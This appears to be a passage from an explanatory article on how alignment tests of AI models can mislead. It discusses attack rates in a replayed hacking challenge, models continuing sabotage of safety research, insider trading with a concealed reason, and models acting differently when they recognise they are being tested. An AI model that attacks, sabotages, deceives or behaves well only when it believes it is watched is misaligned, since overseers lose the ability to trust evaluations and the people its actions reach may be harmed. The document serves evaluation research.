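| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
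| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replay but never got as far as delivering code here. Part of that gap comes from the stricter definition of an attack, but a similar gap appears in a separate UK AISI study of whether models sabotage AI safety research. No model began sabotage unprompted, but when a run started with sabotage already in progress, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time. Starting harmful behaviour and continuing it may well be different weaknesses, and a tester who rebuilds an incident has to decide which to test.

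The 0% rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also need different interpretations. If GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, an easier target might raise its rate, but should affect Opus 5.5 less. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model reached the maximum text length before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs, which is method bias of the kind described at the start.

### Why a lower rate has two readings

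Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both newer than Mythos 5, attacked far less than it did. Their developer may have trained them better, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

Every model knew that it was doing a hacking challenge, which is already a kind of test, so Järviniemi and colleagues separate two more specific beliefs. The first is that the people and systems the model can reach are simulated. A model that believes this may attack because it expects no harm, and the test then overstates the risk. The second is that the testers are watching how the model behaves, which may lead it to hold back, so that the test understates the risk.

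GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of the first. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. The researchers left the model out of their main replay results for the same reason.

The second belief is the problem with the newer Claude models, which mentioned much more often than Mythos 5 that the challenge might be a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when it was asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question may have prompted the idea. The 2% could also be too low, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 warns that the model's awareness of being evaluated is "not always verbalized".

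A simple formula shows how much recognition would have to explain:

measured rate = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀

Here r is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, m₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and m₀ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 was no better trained than Mythos 5, so that m₀ was still about 60%, and that it never attacked when it recognised the test. The measured rate would then be 0.3% only if it recognised the test in 99.5% of runs. We can't rule that out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but a combination of recognition and better training seems more likely. For example, if better training had reduced m₀ to 3% and the model recognised the test in 90% of runs, the measured rate would also be 0.3%.

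By XenoSpectrum's account, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the lower rates, while AISI says it can't rule out that the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's own simulations are a reason to treat the 0.3% with caution. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of these simulations, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The teams counted different outcomes, so the gap between 0.3% and 30% doesn't measure recognition. Both teams found an improvement, but a developer choosing safeguards would want to know which figure is closer to the remaining risk.

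Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested and calculating the rate from the rest creates a selection problem. A model that reasons about its situation may be more likely both to mention a test and to notice that an attack would be wrong. Discarding those runs would then remove some good behaviour that had nothing to do with recognising the test. It would also leave in the runs where the model recognised the test without saying so.

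Models can also be wrong about being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks only when it believes its targets are simulated can therefore still attack real ones, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

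### Length, wording and familiarity in an insider-trading test

A model may also respond differently to a test because the test's text was in its training data. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a study by the Aithos Foundation, looks for this effect in a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues first released in November 2023. The scenario gives an assistant the chance to trade illegally on inside information. In the original experiment, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid the reason for it.

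The Aithos team wrote 200 variants meant to keep the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran every variant 100 times on each model and recorded how often the model made the trade.

Claude Sonnet 4 never traded, whatever the wording. Llama 2 traded more often as the prompts got longer, and its rate with the published prompt was similar to its rate with others of about the same length. Qwen 3 traded in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and at similar rates with variants of about the same length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter ones. Its rates with the remaining variants were high on average but varied widely.

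The study concludes that publishing a safety prompt can create a blind spot around it in models that later train on it. That would be surprising, because testers usually worry that a model will learn to pass a familiar test. But the study's design can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of the prompt's length and wording.

Making a variant much shorter also changes its content, because it has to leave something out, and that might be the pressure that led the model to trade. Adding irrelevant sentences to a short variant would change only its length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did this to check whether an image's length explained its effect.

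Comparing the published prompt with variants of similar length should show the effect of exact wording. For Qwen 3 there is almost no difference, so the cause of its failures is not specific to the published text. For Llama 3.3 the published prompt scored higher than the average of the 50 variants, but it would be more useful to know how many of the 50 scored as high. The published prompt had also already made a model misbehave, so we'd expect it to be stronger than most of its rewordings even for a model that had never seen it. Its low variability doesn't show an unusually fixed response, because repeating one prompt normally gives steadier results than running 50 different ones.

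Familiarity with the published prompt is the hardest to establish. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 trained on data from after the prompt's release, but the study doesn't show that this data included the prompt. Claude Haiku 3 also failed most often on the published prompt and its neighbours, although its training data should predate the release. The Aithos team suggests that, for Haiku 3, the prompt happens to combine length, structure and framing in a way that draws out the behaviour. This could also explain the results for the two newer models.

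A better design would add a similar, unpublished scenario with its own variants. If Qwen 3 also failed most often around that original, familiarity couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also train two copies of an open model, only one of them on the published prompt, and compare their responses.

The results still matter to a tester who wants to replace a leaked prompt. On Qwen 3, a much shorter version of the prompt would have reduced the violation rate from 31% to almost zero, even though the model had not changed.

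### When testers make a test more realistic

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, making the test look more like ordinary use should give a better estimate of how the model behaves elsewhere. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured sabotage in simulated runs that the tested models could not reliably tell apart from real deployment. Checking whether models can tell the difference is useful because a low rate of sabotage alone wouldn't show whether the extra realism had worked. The check still leaves some doubt, since a model might respond during a task to a cue that it doesn't use when asked to classify a whole run.

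Scores from the better test may not be comparable with the old ones. Suppose model A misbehaves in 20% of runs where it doesn't recognise the test and in none where it does, while model B never recognises the test and misbehaves in 12% of runs.

| Version | A recognises | A's measured rate | B's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| More realistic | 10% | 18% | 12% |

A now looks almost twice as unsafe as before and the ranking has reversed, although neither model has changed. No single correction can make scores on the two versions comparable, because the size of the shift depends on how well each model recognised the old version. This is differential item functioning between models.

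Comparisons over time also become less reliable. If the developer halved A's underlying rate to 10% just as the testers switched to the realistic version, the testers would measure 9%. The old score was 10%, so a large improvement would look like almost none. The testers could avoid this by running the realistic version on the older model too.

Making a test more realistic usually changes more than the details that reveal it is a test. Testers may remove an implausibly strong source of pressure, or add the monitoring and code review that a real company would have. UK AISI acknowledges that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages its task only when confident of success. A model could therefore misbehave less in a more realistic version because it has less to gain or expects to fail, even if it recognises the test less often. To isolate the effect of recognition, testers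 would need a version that changes only the giveaway details, such as placeholder names or unnaturally tidy files, and keeps the goal, the pressure and the chance of success the same. They would also need to measure recognition the same way in both versions, because two methods gave recognition rates of 2% and 45% for Mythos 5 in a single evaluation.
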